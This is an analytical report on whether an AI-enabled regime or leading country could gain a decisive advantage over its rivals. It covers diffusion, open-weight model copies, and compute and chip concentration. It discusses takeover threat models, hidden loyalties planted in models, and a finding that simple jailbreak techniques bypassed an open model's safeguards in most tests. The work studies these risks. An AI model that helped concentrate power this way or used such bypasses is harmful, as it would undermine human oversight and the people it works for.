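Much the same could happen with AI research. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had raised the value of their work. They estimated that the tools had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, although METR gives some reasons to doubt the size of these estimates. A rival using year-old AI would get the smaller boost while the leader got the larger one. But the rival would get the larger boost a year later, so weaker tools alone needn't lengthen the lag.

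### Trade, suppliers and precedent

Davidson first argues that countries that trade extensively grow more like one large economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so if the other countries traded with each other, they would have 75% and, by the same equation, would outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can cut the others off without being outgrown.

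Davidson thinks the United States could greatly increase its share of world output through its lead in AI. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he says a similar increase would give the United States about 70%. That is roughly right if the ratio of American to foreign output rises eightfold, which would take the American share from 25% to 73%. The share itself can't rise eightfold, because that would make it 200%. He also points out that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output. That would be less useful to a group that had overthrown the American government, because the allies might not stay.

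The next objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on specialised companies in several countries, and replacing them all at home would be slow and expensive. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A leader that began with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It might accept a few weeks or months of hardship for permanent dominance, use the threat of a break to negotiate a favourable deal, or decouple gradually.

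This reply assumes that both sides would lose the same share of their output, but they might not. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of it while everyone else lost half of theirs, the two sides would have equal output.

Davidson also considers whether countries would refuse to join a dominant bloc for fear of setting a precedent. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25. A bloc of allies might worry about that, but a single government has less reason to, because it can stop part of its own country from breaking away.

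A company would find it much harder than a country to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson imagines a company with a temporary monopoly on frontier AI and $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in nine months. With the one-year doubling time he originally expected soon after AGI, it would reach only about $1.7 trillion in the same period. Davidson bet against the company, but later added that its capital might double faster with the more advanced AI available after a burst of software progress.

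### How a leader's advances reach its rivals

Davidson finds fairly convincing one objection to his argument, that *diffusion*, the spread of a leader's methods, models or products to others, may let followers keep up. Leaders have to discover things that followers can copy, which is partly why Japan and later China grew so much faster than the United States for long periods in the 20th century.

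Published ideas can spread within months. OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1 included a graph of performance against the compute used to answer questions. Davidson thinks that even this graph made similar systems much easier to build. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, having copied and improved on training techniques from American companies.

A group that controlled the state could order its developers to stop publishing, and some developers already withhold a lot for commercial reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed details that "could accelerate other AI developers". But researchers would still know what they had already read, and rivals could still infer from a visibly better product that something works.

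Rivals can distill a model using only its answers, so they can start copying it the day the leader puts it on sale. Distillation is probably the easiest of the rivals' ways of catching up for a regime to block, because outsiders can't distill a model they can't query. The regime could keep its best model private and sell an older one abroad, and the rivals' copies would then be at least as out of date as the model on sale. Selling nothing would be safer, but the regime would lose a lot of revenue and, as Davidson points out, could send customers to Chinese companies.

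Researchers who change jobs take unpublished methods with them, including knowledge of what didn't work. The move takes weeks or months, and the new employer then needs time to use what they know. A regime could stop its researchers from leaving, but it couldn't recall those who had already gone. Kokotajlo (2019) writes in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home by law, but failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise.

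Stealing a model's weights could be the fastest way for a rival to close the gap. The thief gets a finished model without training it, and can use it as soon as they have enough compute to run it. Nuclear secrets took longer to use. Kokotajlo notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its first bomb. But stolen weights don't include the training methods or the next model. If the leader's capability were growing 1,000-fold a year, after four months a stolen model would be a tenth as capable as the leader's newest one.

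A regime can use its police and intelligence services to protect its weights, though Davidson considers both spying and hacking hard to stop. The regime would also have to let its officials and soldiers use the model, which would give thieves more places to look for the weights.

Hardware spreads more slowly. Davidson thinks it's unrealistic to stop another country from obtaining a chip or robot and taking it apart. But a country that knows how a chip is laid out still has to work out how to manufacture it, which may be harder. He gives the example of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, and imagines the United States having to rediscover everything ASML has learned.

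Rivals may not need to copy hardware if the leader has it built in their countries. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so Davidson expects American AI to direct foreign workers, for example Germans using German machines, to build new kinds of robot. Each generation of robots would then help build the next one in Germany. The leader would have to give up much of the money it could make from its AI to prevent this.

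American AI companies now compete for foreign customers, and a government trying to block diffusion would have to stop sales that make the country richer. Davidson therefore thinks a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to prevent diffusion. He thinks the most likely route is a coalition of the United States and its allies extending their chip export controls to hold back authoritarian countries. A coup is another route. The plotters might want world dominance for its own sake, and if obedient AI ran the government and much of the economy, they could block sales that independent companies would have made.

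Even then, the regime would have much more control over what its companies sell than over what people already know. Davidson says diffusion is the part of the argument he is least sure about.

### Leaks at human speed

Diffusion may also be too slow to close the lead. Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, argued in 2019 that AI research could speed up 10 to 100 times while leaks and successful spying sped up much less. Spies would still have to get hired and win people's trust in organisations made up of humans. AI might make spying easier, but it might also make secrets easier to protect.

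Kokotajlo estimated that a 30-year technological lead would have been enough to conquer the world at several points in the past 300 years. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough. A company could keep its discoveries secret for that long by living on investors' money, while still reading everything others published. England couldn't do this because a whole economy leaks much more than one company, and rivals had decades to exploit the leaks. On this basis, Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

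Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in the argument. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) explains that the original post had confused two measures of a lead, the number of ideas that only the leader has and the time a rival would take to get them. If everyone discovers ideas ten times faster, secrets that would once have taken a rival three years to get would take less than four months.

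Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind, just as the follower in Davidson's equation stays 0.25 units behind. This assumes that every project keeps all its discoveries secret. If the leader instead makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The leader's lead in distance grows slightly, but its lead in seconds shrinks dramatically.

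How much this effect helps a rival resisting a regime depends on whether a lead in time or a lead in ideas decides the contest. One commenter asked Kokotajlo whether ideas might count for more than time, and Kokotajlo replied "Maybe". If they do, the effect only slows the growth of the gap and doesn't help the rival catch up. Kokotajlo still expected leaks to speed up less than technology, and thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in the past.

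A seizure could also slow the spread of discoveries to foreign rivals. Most leading American developers compete with one another, and some of what each discovers reaches the others and then foreign rivals. A regime that merged them could keep much of this progress to itself. Kokotajlo thought that a single company making 30% of the strategically important advances at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. A merged American project might make a larger share, although merging the developers would take time and some researchers might refuse to cooperate.

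### When following is easier than leading

Davidson's equation assumes that growth feeds on itself strongly enough to keep getting faster. But ideas also get harder to find, and the leader reaches the harder ones before its rivals do. Let A be the capability of a developer's AI. A simple model that includes both effects makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(α−β), where α measures how strongly improvements in AI boost research and β measures how much harder further progress becomes.

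If α is larger than β, growth accelerates and the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's widens. Davidson's equation is the case where α − β = 1. If α and β are equal, both developers grow exponentially and the ratio stays the same. If β is larger, the ratio shrinks. With α − β = −1, capability rises by the same amount in each unit of time. If that amount is 1, developers starting at 1 and 0.8 reach 1.9 and 1.7 after 0.9 units of time, and the ratio falls from 1.25 to 1.12.

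The Anthropic evidence favours accelerating growth for now. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. Cotra does see diminishing returns. She calculates that AI has to give researchers more and more help just to keep progress at its new, faster rate. The evidence covers about a year of faster progress at one company, which was also adding compute and staff, so it doesn't show which effect will be stronger later.

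This model leaves out what a follower gains by copying. If the leader tries ten methods and only one works, a rival that learns which one can skip the other nine. The more methods fail, the more work copying saves. This could shorten the lag even while the leader's research is accelerating.

But the rival can't copy a method before learning about it. If useful information took three months to reach the rival and the rival could apply it immediately, it would still be three months behind on those methods unless it discovered them independently. If capability grew tenfold a year, that delay would give the leader a 1.8-fold advantage, which a determined rival might be able to withstand. At 1,000-fold growth, the advantage would be 5.6-fold.

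Growth that fast would eventually slow as the leader approached the limits of what technology can do, and its rivals would have time to catch up. Davidson worries about what the leader might do before then. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, and a country temporarily far ahead could claim much of the rest by expanding into space. He doesn't know whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of these resources. But if it had already reached 90% of world output and took only a proportionate share, its rivals would eventually match its technology and still have only a tenth of the energy.

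## What downloaded model weights are worth to their holders

People who have downloaded a model don't have to wait for a leader's methods to reach them, and nobody can cut them off by closing an account. Customers of closed models can lose access. In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to citizens and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. A day later, on 13 June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 to its paying subscribers, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*. It published the weights three days after that. Anyone who downloaded them can still run the model, whatever Z.ai or the US or Chinese government decides.

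### Why nobody can recall a copy

A model's weights are ordinary files. One user's re-posted copy of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, consists of 96 files of about 17 gigabytes each, or 1.6 terabytes. It fits on a 2-terabyte drive and can be downloaded in under four hours over a one-gigabit internet connection. On the day Moonshot published the weights, LMSYS thanked seven cloud companies, including Google Cloud and Nebius, for running the model with its free software (*SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3*, 2026). A regime could order the companies on its own soil to delete their copies, but to eliminate the model it would also have to find every private copy at home and persuade or force other countries to do the same.

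The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards or withdraw the model. UK AISI warns that these options are "lost permanently" once the weights are public. The institute is concerned about criminals, who can strip out the safeguards and work where nobody can monitor them. People resisting a regime would also benefit from the developer's permanent loss of control.

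Holders would also know that their model had stayed the same. A regime that controlled a closed developer could retrain its model to favour the regime, and customers might not notice that they were using a new version. It couldn't do this to a file on someone else's drive. But if the original developer had hidden a loyalty in the model, every copy would have it too. Holders can test a copy in private for as long as they like, which makes such a loyalty easier to find but doesn't guarantee they will find it.

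### How a copy ages

A downloaded model doesn't improve by itself. If the best open model is six months behind the frontier when new releases stop, it will be eighteen months behind a year later. At the rate of 14 ECI points a year that Epoch AI found, the gap would grow from 7 points to 21, slightly more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If the frontier moved twice as fast during that year, the gap would reach 35 points.

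Holders can slow this down by training their copy further. LMSYS trained Kimi K3 on mathematics problems for 12 hours with 64 Nvidia GB300 chips. It kept the original weights fixed and trained a much smaller set of added parameters. On a 30-problem competition paper, the model's score rose from 13 to 23. Any solution over a length limit counted as wrong, so part of the gain may have come from learning to write shorter answers.

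GLM-5.3 is a more impressive example. Z.ai made it solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and it roughly tied with Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index. The two GLM models were released about two months apart. A government with good researchers and enough chips could try something similar with a downloaded model. A group of volunteers probably couldn't, because Z.ai had its own training data and staff who already knew the model well.

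Most holders will therefore depend on new releases, and the strongest open models come from a few Chinese developers, mainly Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it held back the weights at first and gave access only to selected security partners, because the model had become so much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai published the weights on 25 August after about two weeks of safety testing, three days before its own deadline according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Moonshot was still publishing its best models in November, when TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of Kimi K3's successor. But each release is a new decision, and a more dangerous model would give a developer, or the Chinese government, a better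 reason to keep it private.

A seizure of power would change the incentives to release open models. If it happened in the United States, China's leaders might want strong open models to spread because these would hinder the new regime. Or they might keep the best Chinese models for their own defence. If it happened in China, the new regime would control the developers who supply most of the strong open models and could order them to stop.

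Even if Chinese developers wanted to keep releasing open models, an American regime might be able to slow them down. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suspect Z.ai distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai didn't respond to Axios, and the suspicion is unproven. If it's right, a regime that stopped selling access to American models would make the next open models worse.

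### The hardware for one copy

Having the file isn't much use without chips that can hold it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, a common format for weights, they would take up 5.6 terabytes. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) explains that the company trained the model to work with weights of 4 bits each:

2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 terabytes

An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least 18 chips. The re-posted files total 1.6 terabytes, probably because the 4-bit format also stores scaling factors and some parts of the model are kept at higher precision. At that size, the minimum is 21 chips. H100 servers usually contain eight chips, so in practice a holder would need three servers.

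All of the weights have to be in memory, even though the model uses few of them at a time. Kimi K3 is a "mixture of experts". Most of it consists of separate blocks called experts, 896 to a layer, and each layer uses only 16 of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Moonshot AI says 104 billion parameters are active per token, less than 4% of the model. The next token may need different experts, and fetching them from a disk each time would be very slow.

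Newer chips have more memory. LMSYS ran Kimi K3 on eight GB300s, and Dell lists one of its servers as compatible with the model. A university, a large newspaper or a city government could plausibly buy such a machine, but hardly any household could.

Households can run much smaller models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card, costing under $2,500, could run open models that matched the best AI of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, which has 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on the science test GPQA Diamond in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December. Epoch cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The finding is also more than a year old and predates the large jump in hacking ability that the best closed models made in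 spring 2026. Still, it suggests that a regime couldn't deprive people of useful AI just by seizing data centres.

### One copy and thousands of agents

A single server can answer a journalist's questions or review a program. Companies and governments increasingly use AI as *agents*, which work through long tasks by themselves, and a regime might want thousands running at once.

Besides access to the weights, each agent needs memory for the text it is working with. LMSYS reports about 27 kilobytes per token for Kimi K3, so an agent with 100,000 tokens of code and notes needs nearly 3 gigabytes. The simplest way to share the model among eight chips keeps a full copy of this data on every chip. In LMSYS's tests with recorded coding sessions, performance under that arrangement collapsed at 16 simultaneous agents. The same hardware could handle 48 when the data was divided among the chips.

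Those 48 agents together produced 541 tokens a second, or about 11 each. LMSYS got about 113 tokens a second when the model was handling only one request. At six agents per chip, running 10,000 agents would take nearly 1,700 GB300s.

| Hardware | What it can run |
|---|---|
| One gaming card | A small open model |
| 21 H100s | One copy of Kimi K3, with little memory left for users |
| 8 GB300s | Kimi K3 for 48 coding agents |
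| About 1,700 GB300s | Kimi K3 for 10,000 coding agents |

These requirements should fall, even though an old copy won't become more capable. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had dropped about five- to tenfold a year. Part of that drop comes from new models that do the same work more cheaply, which wouldn't help someone left with an old copy. Better software still would, as would better chips if they could buy them. LMSYS's engineers raised Kimi K3's speed for a single request from 44 tokens a second to 113 through software improvements alone.

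### What people could do with a copy

Epoch AI researchers have shown how much an organisation outside the leading companies can do with an open model. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report that GLM 5.3 produced working attacks on all six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in compute, but the Firefox work cost more than $100,000 in total. The researchers spent about another $100,000 on Google Chrome without success. An individual might afford one attack, but the whole project needed an organisation's budget and skilled people.

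Citizens and institutions resisting a regime would mostly want to do less aggressive things, such as checking what the regime tells them. In Singh's account, a coup succeeds partly because nobody contradicts the plotters' claim to have won. Suppose the plotters broadcast a video in which three provincial governors declare their support. A newspaper with its own model could use it to compare the footage with the governors' earlier speeches and search hundreds of local reports for signs of what the governors were actually doing. An AI service under the regime's control might refuse to help or give misleading answers.

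Other newspapers could download the same weights and repeat the check, which they couldn't do with a closed model that its developer had since changed. But the hardest part may be getting people to believe the result. The regime can publish its own analysis and many fakes, and people who distrust the newspaper won't trust its AI either.

Institutions could also audit what the regime supplies. If a new government sent every town hall a program for tax records, officials could use an open model to search the code for hidden functions. Axios reports that GLM-5.2 performed on par with leading American models in two companies' tests of security investigation and vulnerability detection. Auditing another AI model would be much harder. The regime would probably offer its model only as an online service, so auditors could question it but not examine its weights. They would also be using a weaker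 model to look for loyalties that a stronger one might have helped to hide. They would have a better chance of finding them if the regime had been careless.

Securing computer systems against attack is the use with the best track record, though mostly with closed models. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 after getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The Anthropic programme that gave trusted defenders early access to the model found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A regime in control of Anthropic could deny that help to anyone it disliked, but it couldn't withdraw downloaded copies of GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) accept in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that this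 model can also help defenders.

Defenders using an older model would still miss some flaws. Suppose a hospital's network has 20 flaws that the regime's best model can find, and the hospital's model has an 80% chance of finding each one. It will miss four on average. If the chances are independent, the probability that it finds all 20 is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. The hospital can reduce its risk by taking important machines offline, and it knows its own network better than an outsider does, but one missed flaw may still be enough for an attacker.

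Finally, a copy could keep services running if the regime cut off the AI they normally use. A bank or hospital that has never tried switching may find it difficult. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3's output can become highly unstable if a user switches to it from another model partway through a session, and that it may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf. Such decisions could be serious in a hospital. An organisation can manage these problems if it has tested the model beforehand and decided which jobs it can do. Cost may not be the main obstacle. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, based on their developers' advertised prices.

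### Do open weights favour the people resisting?

Open weights might seem useless to the regime's opponents, because the regime can download the same files, has better models of its own, and probably has far more chips.

A regime and its opposition don't gain equally from the same open model. A regime that already controls GPT-6 Astra gains little from Kimi K3, but an opposition that has lost its access to American AI may have no other strong model. Deleting every open model would therefore usually hurt the opposition more than the regime.

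The biggest exception is a group that doesn't control a frontier developer. An army officer planning a coup might not be able to get help from a closed model, because the developer could notice and ban the account. Fasano and colleagues, who work for one of Z.ai's competitors, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Open weights could also help a president whose domestic developers refused to cooperate. The president's staff could run a downloaded model on government chips, so the refusal would set the regime back a few months in capability instead of depriving it of AI entirely. Open models make it harder to deny AI to both the opposition and the plotters.

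Once a regime controls a leading developer, it has a large advantage in any direct contest. Its models would be better at hacking, as the ExploitBench results suggest, and it could run many more of them. Even if both sides used the same coding agent, at six agents per chip, an opposition with 1,000 GB300s could run 6,000 copies, while a regime with a million GB300s could run six million.

How much the regime's advantage matters depends on the task. A newspaper needs to expose a forged video only once, and a programmer who finds a hidden function in the tax software can tell every town hall about it. A regime that wants to watch a whole population has to run agents all the time, which may use up much of its extra compute. The opposition has the easier task when a single success is enough, but it is at a disadvantage when defending hospitals and power stations, because it has to keep every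 attacker out every day with a model that falls further behind if new releases stop.

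## Who owns the computing power and who can cut it off

Two groups running the same model can still be badly matched, because the one with more compute can run more agents. A regime with much more compute could attack more networks at once and still have agents left to look for flaws in its own.

Compute also affects how fast a holder can improve its models, because developers need chips for experiments as well as for the final training run. In Cotra's model, the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of labour times experiments. If AI does the labour, a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute can run a tenth as many AI researchers and a tenth as many experiments. It then progresses one-tenth as fast (√(0.1 × 0.1) = 0.1), unless it can copy what others have found.

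Researchers usually count compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip at 8-bit arithmetic. This measure leaves out differences in memory and software. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a developer with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and the rest to serve its users. A regime that took over OpenAI could stop serving the public and roughly double the compute available for research and training. An independent rival could do the same, but it would lose the revenue that pays for its chips.

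### Five developers

Epoch AI has estimated how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

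Of the five, only OpenAI has published several years of figures for the electrical power of its data centres (1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025). The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because it's unclear how their parent companies divide their chips between frontier AI and other uses.

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but some weren't yet installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses a rough figure of 16 million for the chips in operation, which would give the five developers 38% of the total. If installation took six months instead of three, only 12 million chips would have been running and the five developers' share would be about half. The rest probably goes to smaller developers, open-weight models and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose what people see on Instagram.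 A government that badly needed compute could requisition a lot of it.

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each company's share and adding up the results. For the five developers' shares of their combined compute, this gives:

0.28² + 0.26² + 0.19² + 0.16² + 0.10² ≈ 0.22

Dividing 1 by this index gives the number of equal-sized holders that would be just as concentrated, here about 4.5. The uncertainty in the estimates doesn't change that number much. If Google DeepMind were at the top of its range and the others at their medians, it would fall to 4.1.

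These figures are now a year old, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry. In an example from Epoch AI, the top two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than everyone else. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five, which would leave much less spare compute for a new rival to rent.

### Owners and tenants

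OpenAI and Anthropic together use nearly half of the five developers' compute but own very little of the hardware. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and has also signed deals with Google and Amazon. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. In spring 2026 it added CoreWeave and agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from SpaceX's AI business. Google and SpaceX both have their own frontier developers, so Anthropic relies on two of its competitors for compute.

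Most of the world's AI chips belong to hyperscalers, the few companies with very large numbers of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies don't publish full counts of their chips, so Epoch AI estimated their Nvidia chips from Nvidia's statements about its largest customers, analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. The split between individual companies is therefore less certain than the total for all five, and the data omit some owners.

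Google had about five million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That is about three times as much as Google DeepMind used. In an emergency, Google could give DeepMind far more compute by turning away cloud customers and shutting down other services. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such reserve, and a company that rents them computing power could leave them with almost nothing to run their models on.

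If both tenants lost all their rented compute, the three remaining developers would have a concentration index of 0.38, equivalent to 2.6 holders of equal size. But the landlords would still have the chips. Microsoft and Amazon already run OpenAI's models on their own machines for some customers, and OpenAI doesn't control that compute. A landlord could become a rival holder if it kept the models running after cutting off their developer.

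Contracts normally prevent a cloud provider from cutting off an AI developer's computing power, and renting from several providers gives the developer further protection. If Google's chief executive tried to seize power, Anthropic would still have chips at Amazon. But this doesn't help much against a government that can give orders to every provider.

### One government

The five developers and the five hyperscalers are all American. A group that controlled the US government could therefore face a single domestic pool of compute instead of five independent rivals, even if the developers stayed separate. It could order Microsoft to close OpenAI's account, or send police to SpaceX's data centres in Memphis.

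Some American companies' chips are in other countries, where the US government has less power. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish between the country where a company has its headquarters and the countries where it operates. They link Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but find only one position on Swiss territory. They link Vietnamese companies to one position and find four on Vietnamese territory. They note that neither kind of link is enough to show that a government has control. If a US company had a data centre in Norway, for example, Washington could order the company to lock out its Norwegian customers, and Norway could seize the building. Norway would then have the chips, but it might struggle to run them without the company's staff and software.

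Most of the hardware is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 there, and about 10% in China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, by the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), gives Epoch's US figure for the first half of 2026 as 78%. If each country counts as one holder, the Herfindahl index for compute added since 2022 is at least 0.53, equivalent to fewer than two equal holders.

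*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that just over 60 of the largest data centres, some still under construction in July 2026, accounted for about 27% of the world's AI compute. Only three of the top 60 were in China. Someone who seized all the American sites in this group would still not control most of the world's AI chips, which are in smaller buildings that are harder to find and guard.

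### China and other countries

Estimates of China's share range from about 5% to 18%, depending on what researchers count:

| What is counted | China's share |
|---|---|
| Compute owned by Chinese companies at the end of 2025 | Just over 5% |
| Compute that has ended up in China since 2022 | About 10% |
| Electrical power of AI data centres | About 11.5% |
| Number of AI chips | About 18% |

China's share is larger when measured by electrical power or number of chips because its chips are slower and less efficient. The 5% figure leaves out smuggled chips and the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute, so the 10% figure is probably closer to what China could use in a contest. The United States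 would still have about seven times as much.

China's own chip industry is unlikely to close that gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents against Nvidia's 23 million. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's total, and the top of Epoch's range is only 6%. The practical gap is probably wider, because Huawei's software is less mature.

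Huawei's main problem now is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much usable memory as China supplied to Huawei that year would raise the figure to only about 11%.

Other countries have even less. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, estimates that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute, measured by power. The world total was around 30 gigawatts at the start of the year, so Europe had about 1.5 gigawatts, less than OpenAI alone was using. American companies presumably own some of Europe's compute.

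This may change by the end of the decade. The forecast lists plans for a 5-gigawatt site in the United Arab Emirates and other very large sites in Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. It puts Europe at almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, and countries outside the United States, China and Europe at about 11% of the world's compute. Companies may never build some of these sites. Most of them would need American chips, so a US regime could try to stop them before they were finished.

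For now, China is the only country outside the United States with enough compute to run AI on a comparable scale, though its supply is several times smaller. An American regime can't order China's data centres to close.

### What holders need from one another

To make an AI chip, a manufacturer has to package processors together with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, using thousands of tiny connections. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but virtually all the leading AI chips come from Taiwan, according to Lawfare. The memory comes largely from South Korean companies such as Samsung and SK Hynix. The Taiwanese factories need machines from the Dutch company ASML.

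A US regime would depend on foreign countries for new chips. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could refuse to supply it and sell to its rivals instead. According to the think tank IFP, American and Chinese orders already compete for the same scarce manufacturing capacity, so refusing one customer frees capacity for another. But Taiwan might be reluctant to refuse because it depends on American support against China.

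China is in a weaker position. Huawei's best chip of 2025 used processors from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from South Korea, much of which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. In a separate analysis, it estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States.

A holder that loses access to new chips can go on training new models with the ones it has. The H100 first shipped in 2022, and it still has about twice the arithmetic speed of Huawei's best chip in 2026. Some of the holder's chips will break, but if a tenth of them failed every year, nearly three-quarters would still be running after three years.

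A bigger problem is that everyone else keeps buying more. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a lower figure of 2.6-fold for a recent year, but says that the capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, because newer chips have better memory and connections as well as faster processors. If a holder stopped getting chips, its compute would shrink compared with that of a holder who kept up with the rest of the world:

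| Growth per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold (all AI compute, recent year) | 38% | 15% | 6% |
| 3.3-fold (all AI compute, average since 2022) | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 4.6-fold (capacity for agents, recent year) | 22% | 5% | 1% |

The compute sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Total compute can't grow much faster than that for long, so the first row is probably a better guide to the next few years than the second. A rival cut off from supplies would still be a serious opponent for several months, but much weaker after two years.

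During a war over Taiwan, nobody could get many new chips. The United States and China would both have to rely on the chips they already owned, so the American lead in computing power, about seven to one, would change slowly. This would suit an American regime much better than a boycott aimed only at the United States, which would let its rivals keep adding chips.

Electricity is harder to stockpile. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts could supply about 1.5 million American homes, and backup generators can't easily replace that much power for long. Whoever controls the local grid can usually shut down a large data centre, wherever its owner is based.

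### Legal powers over chips

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who needs a licence to export advanced AI chips. A new BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule extends these controls to foreign data centres that rent compute to Chinese companies. Epoch AI noted earlier that US rules generally allowed such rentals.

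The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H100s. Operators can't avoid it by splitting the work between data centres that function as one. The rule also covers chips already abroad if someone transfers them for this purpose, even if the current owner wasn't involved in the original sale. Data centres that were already renting this much compute to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

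The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. A Brazilian company that wants its own large cluster now needs the US government's permission, while an American company can build one in Brazil more easily. BIS also kept the worldwide scope of a rule that lets it control chips made abroad with American technology, which could help a regime put pressure on Taiwanese factories.

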